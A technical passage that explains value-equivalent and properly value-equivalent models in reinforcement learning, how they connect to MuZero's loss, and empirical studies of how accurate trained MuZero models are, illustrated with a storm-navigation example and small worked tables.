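Grimm and colleagues compared the two approaches in three small environments. In Four Rooms, an agent walks through a grid of 68 squares towards a rewarded corner, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart to balance a pole, and five continuous numbers describe the state.

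The researchers collected data with a policy that chose actions at random, and trained both kinds of model on it. They trained the value-equivalent models to minimise the difference between the models' Bellman updates and updates estimated from the data. They then planned with each model and measured how well the resulting policy performed in the real environment.

The Four Rooms and Catch experiments limited the models' capacity by restricting the *rank* of their transition matrices. A model of rank 10, for instance, has ten basic predictions about the next state, and its prediction for any state is a mixture of those ten. The Cart-Pole models were neural networks with a similar restriction on their weights.

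In the first set of experiments, on Four Rooms and Catch, $\mathcal{V}$ contained the true value functions of randomly generated policies. The value-equivalent models led to better policies than maximum likelihood in every comparison, averaged over 30 runs, and the gap was largest under the tightest rank limits. This fits the theory, because ignoring details that don't affect values helps more when the model is smaller. But the comparison was not quite even, because the researchers computed those value functions from the real environment, which gave the value-equivalent models information that the maximum-likelihood models lacked.

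The second set of experiments removed this advantage. For Catch, the functions indicated which cluster of similar states the agent was in. For Cart-Pole, each training step used five new neural networks with random weights as the functions. Value equivalence still did better in most settings, sometimes by a wide margin, so its success did not depend on knowing true values in advance.

Even with many functions, these models had a lot of freedom. The transition rule in Catch has 186,750 free parameters, and each new function fixes at most 750 of them. The choice of functions also affects what a model may ignore. A randomly generated policy picks an action for each state separately. In the storm game, it would act differently in two states that differed only in the storm, so its value function would depend on the storm. Training on such functions would push the model to predict the storm, even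 though the best way to play ignores it.

Methods of this kind produced weaker results on larger problems. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) observed that they had performed poorly in practice despite promising theory, especially in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one likely cause. A model trained only to match values can predict states unlike any in the data. Value estimates for such states are unreliable, and training then fits the model to those bad estimates.

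One remedy, called VaGraM, compares the predicted next state with the observed one but gives more weight to errors that would change the value. It would heavily penalize an error in the ship's position and ignore one in the storm's. In two simulated robot tasks, this loss remained stable when early value estimates were poor. With large networks, it also produced models similar to those trained by maximum likelihood, so a model trained to prioritize value may still learn most of the environment's dynamics if it has the capacity. This is only indirect evidence about value equivalence, however, because VaGraM trains the model to predict the observed next state, which value equivalence does not require.

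*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that value-aware losses help most when a model lacks the capacity to represent its environment fully. Value equivalence would allow MuZero to leave out the storm, but its latent state has more capacity than it needs, so limited capacity is unlikely to make MuZero do so.

### Applying the definition to MuZero

To apply the definition to MuZero, one has to identify its policies and functions. Grimm and colleagues suggest treating the action sequences the agent has played as the policies, and the separate outputs of the prediction network as the functions. In Atari, these outputs are the 601 probabilities that make up the value prediction and the probability of each action. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this wide range of policies and functions may explain why MuZero outperformed its predecessors. They present this reading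 as a conjecture that ignores many details of the algorithm. A later, weaker condition called proper value equivalence fits MuZero's loss more closely.

On this reading, even 601 value outputs don't require the model to predict the storm if none of them depends on it. The policy outputs might depend on it, if the search has an arbitrary preference related to the storm. The model would then have to predict the storm's movement to get later policies right.

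The definition also takes the states as given, whereas MuZero learns its latent states along with the model. Grimm and colleagues left open whether value equivalence could also guide that learning. Their theorems therefore constrain what the dynamics function $g$ must predict, but not what the representation function $h$ may encode. A probe might clearly detect the storm in a latent state that $h$ has just computed from the screen, but find no trace of it after $g$ has unrolled the model a few steps.

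## Proper value equivalence and its link to MuZero's loss

Under the 2020 definition of value equivalence, someone has to choose the functions on which a model's Bellman updates must be correct. If one of those functions depends on a detail of the environment, such as a storm, the model has to predict that detail. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) removed the need to choose these functions. Their condition instead requires each policy in a chosen set to have the same value function in the model as in the environment. They also derived an inequality that connects this condition to MuZero's loss.

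### Looking several steps ahead

Applying the Bellman operator $k$ times looks $k$ steps ahead. A model is *order-k value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v=\mathcal{T}_\pi^k v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

The 2020 definition is the case $k=1$. For larger $k$, a model may be wrong about single steps as long as its errors cancel by step $k$.

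Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and only one action. The action leads from A to B with a reward of 1, and from B back to A with a reward of 0. The discount is 0.9. A model wrongly predicts that each state leads back to itself, with a reward of 0.526 in A and 0.474 in B. If the value estimates start at zero in both states, the updates for state A are as follows.

| Applications of the operator | Environment | Model |
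|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.426 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Limit | 5.263 | 5.263 |

The model gives the correct value at every even order, whatever the starting estimate. After two steps, the environment has returned to its starting state, the model has stayed in that state throughout, and the model's two rewards add up to the correct discounted total. Grimm and colleagues used rings of this kind, of any length, in their proofs. In general, a model that is equivalent at order $k$ is also equivalent at every multiple of $k$, provided that $\mathcal{V}$ contains the Bellman updates of its members. The table shows that equivalence at order 2 does not imply equivalence at order 3.

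As $k$ grows, the updates converge to the policy's value function from any starting estimate, so the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ no longer matters. The condition that remains is *proper value equivalence*:

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

Applying the model's Bellman operator once to the true value function $v_\pi$ is enough to test for proper value equivalence. For state A the result is $0.526+0.9\times5.263=5.263$, so the value there is unchanged. A Bellman operator leaves only one function unchanged, so if $v_\pi$ is unchanged in every state, it must be the model's own value function. The same test works with any number of steps $k$, so the size of $v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v_\pi$ can serve as a training loss. However, an agent has to estimate $v_\pi$ before it can use this loss.

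### Features that no value depends on

Suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value function of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Grimm and colleagues proved that a model with the right rewards and the right probabilities for the next $x$ is properly value-equivalent whatever dynamics it gives $y$, because the distribution of $y$ doesn't affect the average next value. Their proof constructs one such model for each possible value of $y$, in which $y$ jumps to that value and stays there. If $y$ is the background of a game and can take a million forms, there are at least a million properly value-equivalent models.

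In the storm game, $x$ describes the ship and the rocks, and $y$ describes the storm. The theorem allows a model in which the storm stands still or runs backwards, which is the omission that the natural abstraction hypothesis gives reason to doubt.

But the theorem applies only if the values of *every* policy in $\Pi$ don't depend on the storm, so $\Pi$ can't include policies that steer by it. In the simplest version of the game, the front alternates between the left and right halves of the screen. Steering left always earns 1 and steering right always earns 0. The table compares the true game with a model that has the right rewards but a front that never moves. Each entry gives the policy's value when the front is on the left, then when it is on the right.

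| Policy | True game | Frozen front |
|---|---|---|
| Always steer left | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Always steer right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Steer towards the front | 5.26, 4.74 | 10, 0 |
| Steer away from the front | 4.74, 5.26 | 0, 10 |

If $\Pi$ contains only the policies that always steer one way, the frozen model is properly value equivalent. If $\Pi$ also includes either of the policies whose actions depend on the front, the model is no longer properly value equivalent.

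### The planning guarantee and its price

A model that gives every deterministic policy its true value function is good enough for optimal planning. Suppose the best deterministic policy in the model were worse, in the real environment, than some other deterministic policy. Because the model's values are correct for both, the other policy would also have a higher value in the model, which contradicts the first being best there.

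The set does not need to include stochastic policies. Grimm and colleagues give an example of a three-state environment and a model in which every deterministic policy has the same value in both, but a policy that mixes its actions does not. Leaving out stochastic policies therefore admits more models, which helps an agent of limited capacity. In a test with models of restricted rank, training on deterministic policies led to better plans than training on stochastic ones as the rank fell. Removing a deterministic policy from the set is unsafe without extra knowledge, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

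Grimm and colleagues write that several models generally satisfy this condition even when $\Pi$ contains all policies. In the two-state ring, for example, the wrong model has the right values for the only policy there is. The number of models that satisfy the condition depends on how much the agent's choices matter.

In the reduced storm game, only the true model is properly value equivalent. Always steering left is worth 10 in both states, so the model must satisfy $10=r+0.9\times10$, which makes the reward for steering left 1. By the same reasoning, the reward for steering right must be 0. Steering towards the front is worth 5.26 when the front is on the left, so $5.26=1+0.9\times4.74$, and the average next value must be 4.74. This requires the front to always move to the right. The remaining policies and states fix the other transitions, so the model has to predict the storm perfectly.

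The same argument works in larger environments. If changing the agent's action in one state affects the value, it moves the value function in a direction that changes in other states cannot reproduce. If such a change is possible in every state, the deterministic policies supply enough equations to determine every reward and transition probability. More than one exact model can exist only if there is some state where the choice of action doesn't affect the value.

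One theorem therefore allows a model to drop the storm if the policies ignore it, but the other, the planning guarantee, also covers policies that follow the storm. A model can drop the storm and keep the guarantee if the planner considers only policies that ignore it, because the proof only compares the environment's best policy with the one the planner picks. The model then needs the right values only for those policies, and it can give the storm any dynamics. However, the designer or the agent must already know that the storm is irrelevant. Even without that knowledge, the frozen model would happen to give the right plan, because always steering left is the best policy in it too.

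### Impossible moves in Four Rooms

Grimm and colleagues also trained models for proper value equivalence in a 104-square version of Four Rooms. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and entering the top right square earns a reward of 1. The training targets were the value functions of 100,000 randomly generated policies. When the researchers simulated the environment's optimal policy in one of the trained models, the agent made many diagonal moves, which the real environment does not allow.

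The values can still be accurate because a diagonal jump does no harm if the average next value stays right. Grimm and colleagues say that such errors must balance out under every policy. They probably balance only approximately, because the direction of a move matters in every square of Four Rooms, so only the true dynamics would give exact agreement on all policies. But random policies seldom reach the reward, so most of the training values far from it are close to zero, and a wrong move there adds almost nothing to the loss. The experiment is good evidence that very wrong dynamics can produce nearly right values.

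The researchers trained models from 120 random starting points for each of several orders of value equivalence. The final models varied more at higher orders, both overall and among those that supported optimal planning.

*Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) extends the theory from exact equality to errors of limited size. If a model's value for every policy is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the policy it ranks best is within $2\epsilon$ of optimal in the environment, because the model can overrate that policy by $\epsilon$ and underrate the optimal one by $\epsilon$. Errors in the Bellman updates are more serious because they accumulate. If the model's $k$-step updates of the true value functions are off by at most $\epsilon$, its values can be off by as much as $\epsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$, which is about $67\epsilon$ for five steps at MuZero's Atari discount of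 0.997.

The extension also qualifies the advice to train on as many functions as possible. In another Four Rooms test, Grimm and colleagues varied the rank of the models and the number of random functions they had to match. Some of the lowest-rank models planned better with fewer functions to match, since they could match those more accurately.

### From MuZero's loss to a value function

MuZero never computes the proper value-equivalence loss, but Grimm and colleagues showed that a simplified version of its own loss limits how large that loss can be. The simplified loss for one starting state is

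$$\ell^\mu(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(V_{t+k}-v(z_t^k)\big)^2+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z_t^k)\big)^2$$

Here $z_t^k$ is the latent state after $k$ imagined steps, $v$ and $\tilde r$ are the model's value and reward predictions, and $V$ is the $n$-step value target. This loss uses squared errors instead of MuZero's classification losses and omits the policy loss. The derivation also assumes that the search returns the same value estimate as the value network, and that the data come from the current behaviour policy $\pi$.

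The argument starts by averaging the loss over the states that the behaviour policy visits. An average of squared errors is never smaller than the square of the average error, so the loss is at least as large as the squared errors in the *expected* predictions. Dropping some of the value terms can only make the total smaller. Three kinds of error remain:

- the change in $v$ after $n$ real Bellman steps, which would be zero if $v$ were the true value function
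- the gap between the expected value prediction and its expected target after $K$ imagined steps
- the gaps between expected and predicted rewards along the way.

The next step is to show that these errors also limit the proper value-equivalence loss, $\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi\|$. The true value function $v_\pi$ is unknown, so the derivation replaces it with the network's estimate $v$. The price is a multiple of the distance between them, which is at most $\|\mathcal{T}_\pi^n v-v\|/(1-\gamma^n)$. It then compares $K+n$ real Bellman steps applied to $v$ with $K$ model steps applied to $v$. Their difference consists of errors in the first $K$ rewards and an error in the value that follows, both of which the loss already contains. Putting the two halves together gives

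$$\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi\|^2\;\le\;C\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell^\mu(S_t)\big]$$

The norm weights each state by how often the behaviour policy visits it. If training drives the right-hand side to zero, the model is properly value equivalent for $\pi$ in the states that $\pi$ visits.

The constant $C$ depends on a further assumption, which Grimm and colleagues call modest, that the value error in the worst state is at most $g$ times the root-mean-square error over visited states. If the only error is in a state that the agent occupies on one step in 10,000, $g$ must be at least 100. If the agent never visits that state, no value of $g$ satisfies the assumption. Even with the smallest possible $g$ of 1, MuZero's Atari settings ($K=5$, $n=10$, $\gamma=0.997$) make $C$ about 4,800, so a loss of 0.01 would still allow an error of almost 7. The inequality explains why lowering MuZero's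 loss tends to produce a value-equivalent model, but it is far too loose to show that a trained model is value-equivalent.

Averaging also discards some of what the loss measures. In a game with chance events, even a perfect model cannot predict each reward, so the loss and the bound both stay above zero. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that if the model makes random predictions, their variance can shift the minimum of MuZero's value loss away from the correct Bellman update. For a deterministic model like MuZero's, averaging mostly makes the bound too loose. Suppose the model overestimates the reward by 1 after one action and underestimates it by 1 after another. The errors cancel when averaged over an equal mix of the two actions, but MuZero predicts rewards for the actions the agent took, so its loss penalizes both errors.

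### One policy or all of them

The inequality covers only the behaviour policy, whereas the planning guarantee depends on all deterministic policies. This matters because planning consists largely of evaluating actions the agent would not otherwise take. If the behaviour policy in the reduced storm game always steers left, a model can predict a reward of 5 for steering right and still have a loss of zero.

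Further training would correct this mistake. The search would recommend steering right, the agent would earn nothing, and training on the new data would lower the prediction. The opposite mistake is more persistent, because if the model undervalues a good action, the search avoids it and the agent may never collect the data that would show the error. MuZero picks its moves partly at random, which helps, but it rarely picks a move that its search visited only a few times. He et al. found that MuZero's models become less accurate for policies further from the behaviour policy.

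Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by training on more policies. They stored up to 128 earlier versions of MuZero's policy and value outputs and added a loss that required the current model to also predict the value of each stored policy. The rewards still came from games played by the current policy, so they corrected for this with V-trace, which reweights the data by how likely the stored policy was to take the same actions.

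They tested the change on 57 Atari games with 500 million frames of play, a fortieth of the 20 billion in MuZero's original experiments. The median score relative to humans improved. The modified agent had a higher average score on 32 games and a lower one on 21. The agents tied on the other four, including Montezuma's Revenge, where both scored zero. Among the larger differences, the score rose from about 27,500 to 141,700 on Seaquest and fell from about 79,400 to 54,100 on Wizard of Wor.

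A test across all the games gave $p=0.044$, with three random seeds per game, so the evidence for an improvement is fairly weak. The evidence for the theory is weaker still, because extra prediction targets often help a network learn useful features whether or not they make its model more value equivalent. The past policies are also a tiny and unrepresentative sample of all deterministic policies, since they are all earlier versions of the current one. Grimm and colleagues note that training on stored games from past policies, as MuZero Reanalyze does, may bring some of the same benefit.

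The extra loss could also affect what information the model retains. Early policies are close to arbitrary. If one of them responded to the storm, the model would have to keep tracking the storm to predict that policy's value, even after the current policy had learned to ignore it.

### Older ideas about which states to merge

Researchers had studied what an agent can safely ignore long before MuZero, under the name *state abstraction*. An abstraction is a function that sorts states into groups, and the agent then treats all the states in a group as one. The strictest common kind is *bisimulation*. According to the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states $s$ and $s'$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

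$$r(s,a)=r(s',a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{u\in C}p(u|s,a)=\sum_{u\in C}p(u|s',a)$$

States in the same group must give the same reward and have the same probability of moving into each group, but they may lead to different states within a group. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where a bisimulation can keep the position and dirtiness of each dish and ignore the wallpaper. In the storm game, a bisimulation merges all states that differ only in the storm.

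*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges such ideas in an order. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarizes the five kinds of abstraction and what each preserves. In the table, the *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$.

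| Abstraction | What the states in a group have in common | Is the best plan in the grouped model always optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Rewards and probabilities of reaching each group | Yes |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | Action values under every policy | Yes |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Action values under optimal play | Yes |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | The best action and its value | Yes |
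| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | The best action | No |

The order runs from the finest grouping to the coarsest. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that bisimulation, the model-matching extreme, has to preserve both rewards and transitions, while grouping by action values, the value-matching extreme, only requires the values to agree.

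Walsh and colleagues illustrate the coarser kinds with a grid world whose state also includes a colour and a counter. The colour affects only the penalty for an action that never helps. $Q^*$-irrelevance keeps the colour, because the value of that action depends on it, and drops the counter. $a^*$-irrelevance drops both. $\pi^*$-irrelevance keeps only the horizontal position, and planning with what remains gives a poor policy.

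The place of $Q^\pi$-irrelevance in the order depends on the same condition as the superfluous-feature theorem, because bisimilar states have equal action values only under policies that act the same way in both. In the reduced storm game, a bisimulation merges the two positions of the front. But for an agent that will steer towards the front from the next move on, steering left now is worth 5.26 if the front is on the left and 5.74 if it is on the right.

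He and colleagues describe properly value-equivalent models as $Q^\pi$-irrelevance abstractions for the policies in $\Pi$. The reviewers of the 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues had already noticed the resemblance. One asked how value equivalence differed from the $Q^\pi$ abstraction in the 2006 classification and complained that the paper missed most of the work on state abstraction. Grimm and colleagues replied that the references were not relevant, and the reviewer still recommended rejection. The other three reviewers were more favourable but also asked for a proper discussion of this literature, and one of them suspected that a simple reduction connected the two approaches.

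The 2021 paper answers that bisimulation concerns how to represent states, while proper value equivalence concerns which model to learn once the states are given. The two-state ring supports this distinction, because its wrong model keeps A and B separate, as their values differ, but gets every transition wrong. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly classify value equivalence as weaker than preserving rewards and one-step dynamics.

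The reviewers' point still applies to MuZero, which has to solve both problems at once. If MuZero played perfectly, its policy target would be the best action and its value target would be that action's value, as in $a^*$-irrelevance. It would then not have to represent the colour in the grid world. But an agent that occasionally tries the useless action also has to predict the penalty for it, so its latent state must contain the colour.

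## How close trained models come to value equivalence

Training never drives MuZero's loss to zero, so the link between that loss and proper value equivalence does not establish how accurate a trained model is. Its accuracy depends on whether the model with the lowest loss is correct and on how close training gets to that model. Researchers have proved results about the lowest loss in simplified settings, but otherwise they have had to train agents and measure the errors.

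### A loss that penalizes randomness

Suppose a current carries the ship either into open water or onto a sandbank, with equal probability. Open water has a value of 10 and the sandbank a value of 0, so a correct model gives an expected value of 5. Now suppose a model predicts outcomes at random with exactly these probabilities. For each training example, the loss is the squared difference between the value of the outcome the model draws and the value of the outcome in the recorded game. Half the time the outcomes match and the loss is 0. Otherwise it is 100, so the average loss is 50. A model that always predicts a single state with a value of 5 is off by 5 every time, so its average loss is only 25.

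*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* gives the general rule. If $V$ is the value function, $p$ the environment and $\hat p$ the model, the average loss for one step is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[V]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V)+\mathrm{Var}_{p}(V)$$

The first term is the error in the expected value, the only error that matters for value equivalence. The last term is the same for every model. The middle term penalizes the model's own randomness, even when the model is the true one.

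The penalty does no harm if the game contains a state with a value of exactly 5. If the closest state has a value of 4, a wrong model gets a lower loss than the true one.

| What the model predicts | Expected value | Loss | Loss without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water or sandbank, equally likely (the truth) | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Always a state worth 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Always a state worth 4 | 4 | 26 | 26 |
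| Always the sandbank | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If open water and the sandbank are the only two states, every model has a loss of 50, whatever probabilities it gives them, so the loss can't be used to tell which model is right.

This kind of loss is *uncalibrated*, meaning that minimizing it can select a wrong model even when a right one is available. The proposed correction draws several predictions from the model for each training example, averages their values, and subtracts an estimate of the variance that remains in the average. It needs extra samples from the model, which take little compute, but none from the environment.

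MuZero's loss has a second problem with random models, because it trains the value function as well as the model. Even a perfect model may draw open water in a training example where the real ship hit the sandbank, and the loss then pulls the value of open water towards 0. Because the two draws are independent, the targets for open water and for the sandbank both average 5. This part of the loss therefore pulls the two values together, although planning depends on recognising that one state is much better than the other. Subtracting the variance corrects the average of the two values but does not guarantee that each is right. The researchers therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model, and training the value function with an ordinary method that compares each real state with what followed it.

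MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so its predictions have no variance for the loss to penalize. The loss is calibrated even when the environment is random, provided that one predicted state can represent a range of outcomes.

### One predicted state for many outcomes

In *λ-models*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) proved that a model can match the expected next value by predicting a single latent state. The expected next value always lies between the lowest and highest state values. If the value changes continuously across a connected set of latent states, it passes through every number in between, so some latent state has exactly the expected value, and the dynamics function only has to output that state. They then show that a single well-behaved function can do this for every starting state.

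An advantage of training on value is that the model can represent a coin toss without random predictions, which it would need if it had to reproduce the full distribution of next states, as Dreamer's model does.

The theorem requires the set of states to be connected and compact, which roughly means that it has no gaps and is bounded. The transition probabilities, the encoder and the value function must all be continuous, and the encoder must give each state a different latent state. Board games violate the first condition because their positions are separate points. This may not matter much in practice, since MuZero's dynamics function can output vectors that match no real position, and one of those may have the right value. The theorem does not show what happens when the encoder gives different states the same latent state.

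The theorem also covers only one step and one value function. A model might predict a state worth 5 that gets its value from an immediate reward of 5, whereas the ship's reward for reaching open water might come much later. The model would then have the right value after one step but the wrong reward on the next. It can also give the wrong value under a second value function. If that function assigns 100 to open water, 0 to the sandbank and 25 to the predicted state, the correct average is 50 but the model gives 25. MuZero unrolls for five steps and predicts rewards and policies along the way, so it needs more than the theorem guarantees. The proof shows that a suitable dynamics function exists, but training may not find it.

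### Testing the correction

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* reports two sets of experiments comparing MuZero's loss with Farahmand's iterative loss, which trains only the model and leaves the value function to a separate method.

The first set of experiments used Garnet problems, which are small, randomly generated decision processes. Each had 50 states, with 10 possible successors per state and an adjustable amount of randomness in the transitions. The researchers fixed the policy, supplied the true rewards, restricted the models' rank, and measured the error in the resulting values over 1,000 problems. Correcting Farahmand's loss made no difference when the environment was almost deterministic, but gave the most accurate values when there was more randomness. MuZero's loss performed badly even in deterministic environments. This fits the theory,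 because the bias comes from the model's randomness rather than the environment's, and the models' predictions were very random at the start of training. Correcting MuZero's loss didn't fully solve the problem. In environments with little randomness, training tended to get stuck because it made the values of different states more alike before it made the model less random.

The second set of experiments used neural networks on seven tasks in which an agent controls a simulated humanoid or dog, the hardest bodies to control in a standard control benchmark. The researchers knew of no reliable open-source replication of MuZero, so they built on TD-MPC, a continuous-control agent that uses MuZero's loss but needs less computation. All the main agents also had a self-prediction loss.

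Correcting MuZero's loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. Farahmand's loss outperformed MuZero's overall. On the dog tasks, stochastic models did better than deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because randomness makes it harder for the agent to exploit errors in its model. On the humanoid tasks, deterministic models trained with Farahmand's loss did best.

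These results support the practical advice better than they support the explanation. With Farahmand's loss, the correction made the model's predictions more varied, as the theory predicts, but hardly changed the value errors. The researchers suspect that most of the gain from correcting MuZero's loss came from better training of the value function.

Farahmand's loss performed surprisingly well, given that earlier studies had found it unstable. Voelcker and colleagues traced much of the instability to models that predicted the raw state. When they gave every method a latent state, all the losses they compared worked better, and Farahmand's and MuZero's behaved similarly. Some of the disappointing results for value-aware learning in continuous control may therefore be due to network design rather than the principle.

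### A setting where the method provably works

The strongest positive result is a proof by Tian and colleagues for *linear-quadratic-Gaussian control*, the classic problem of controlling a noisy linear system with a quadratic cost. An agent that knew the system would use the *Kalman filter* to compute the expected state from all past measurements and actions. The MuZero-style method learns this estimate without knowing the system or predicting any measurements.

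The method has four steps.

1. It drives the system with random actions and records the measurements, actions and costs.
2. It fits a quadratic function $h^\top N h$, plus a constant, that predicts the total cost of the next few steps from the recent history $h$. It then factors the fitted matrix as $N=M^\top M$. The latent state is $Mh$, so its squared length is the predicted cost.
3. It fits a second function of the same kind, which predicts the total cost one step later from the history and the next action. This gives the dynamics. The two fits may use different coordinates, so a further regression lines them up.
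4. It fits the cost of a single step and computes the best controller for the learned model with standard equations.

The second step predicts a total cost because the cost of one step can be uninformative, as Tian and colleagues explained in the first part of this work. Suppose the state consists of a position $x$ and a velocity $w$, the next position is $0.9x+w$, and the cost of each step is the square of the position. The current cost is $x^2$, which doesn't depend on the velocity. The total over two steps is $x^2+(0.9x+w)^2$, which is zero only when $x$ and $w$ are both zero. A latent state that predicts this total for every position and velocity must therefore include the velocity. MuZero's value target has the same effect over a much longer period.

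The method recovers the Kalman filter's estimate, rotated and rescaled so that directions with more effect on the total cost have larger values. The controller's average cost exceeds the lowest possible by an amount proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the recorded run.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The system must settle down when left alone, and all the measurements must contain some noise. The actions must be able to influence every part of the state, and every part must eventually affect both the measurements and the costs. The required length of the run also grows with the eighth power of the number of entries in the history, so doubling the history multiplies the required length by at least 256. Tian and colleagues attribute this inefficiency to learning from a single number, the cost, instead of from whole measurements.

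A storm that never affects the cost breaks the assumption about costs, but the second step suggests that the method could still drop it. The storm contributes nothing to the true matrix $N$, whose nonzero eigenvalues correspond only to the parts of the state that affect the cost. Tian and colleagues point out that counting the large eigenvalues shows how many dimensions the latent state needs. If the method kept only the dimensions with large eigenvalues, it would drop the storm. MuZero doesn't count the dimensions it needs and remove the rest, so this argument doesn't carry over to its much larger latent state.

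The random actions also matter because they make the data cover everything the system can do. MuZero learns from its own games, which cover a narrower range of actions as it improves.

### Errors in trained MuZero models

He and colleagues measured how far trained MuZero models are from value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land using its engines, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Cart Pole and Breakout were already deterministic, and they made Lunar Lander deterministic too, so an exact deterministic model was possible in principle, and the bias from random predictions cannot explain any errors they found.

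Their measure compares the rewards that follow a sequence of $h$ actions with the rewards the model predicts for the same actions:

$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

Here $r$ is the real reward and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. In standard Cart Pole, for example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. If a sequence of eight actions drops the pole after five steps and the model predicts that it stays up, the error is about 3. To evaluate a policy, the researchers averaged the real and predicted totals over the action sequences the policy might produce, then took the difference between the two averages.

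This test is stricter than proper value equivalence. The two-state ring model, which wrongly predicts that each state leads back to itself, has the right value function but would have an error of 0.474 for a single step from state A. However, MuZero's loss includes every predicted reward separately, so a model with such errors also fails to match its training targets.

He et al. first tested the easiest case, the policy that had produced the training data. Errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily with sequence length, up to the number of steps the models had unrolled in training (10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 for Breakout). The models were therefore not fully accurate even for their own behaviour policy and within the range they had trained on.

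He et al. next tested every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. Cart Pole has two actions, so this meant 256 sequences from each state. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to take. This held in all three games and at every stage of training they examined, and the pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on. They suggest this was because the behaviour policy was becoming more deterministic, which would leave the model with less experience of other sequences.

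Most unlikely sequences are bad play, and an agent may not need accurate predictions for them. The third test therefore used policies that the agent had followed at other points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies that the same agent later learned. These errors are more serious than errors on bad play, because planning is supposed to find better policies than the current one. If a model doesn't assign a high value to a good policy, a deeper search in that model will not find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

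### Searching without the policy prior

A model with inaccurate values can still be useful for planning, since a planner needs only to rank the actions correctly. He et al. tested this by running the search with the learned model and with the true one, each once with the policy prior and once with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same initial probability. They also removed the value network from the search and estimated the value of each new node by playing random actions in the model, so that the results would depend on the model alone.

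| Game | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, far below the true model | Better than the policy prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy prior alone |

Even where search with the learned model improved on the policy prior, the gain was small compared with the gain from search with the true model. Errors in the learned model therefore limited how much planning could achieve.

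The complete failures partly reflect how hard the test was. In Lunar Lander, the search looked up to 128 steps ahead using a model trained on 10 steps. MuZero never uses its model this way, because it uses the value network to evaluate each node as soon as it adds it. When the researchers ran the normal search with the value network, it clearly outperformed the policy prior throughout training. The experiment is good evidence that the model can't replace a simulator, but weaker evidence that it contributes little to MuZero's usual search, where the value network estimates the return beyond the steps searched.

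In AlphaZero, the policy prior saves time by directing the search towards promising moves. In MuZero, it also keeps the search where the model is accurate, because it favours the actions that dominate the training data. He et al. compared the policy prior with a uniform prior in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller. MuZero therefore takes some account of its model's uncertainty, although it has no explicit estimate of it.

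### Where search helps

If the learned model supports only limited planning, some other part of MuZero must account for much of its success. MuZero uses search to produce policy targets, to choose moves while collecting training data, and to choose moves in tests after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three simulated control problems. In the scores below, 0% is a network with random weights and 100% is the full MuZero agent.

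| Variant | Policy targets | Moves during training | Moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of lookahead | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7% |
| Data | One step of lookahead | Full search | Policy prior | 66.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

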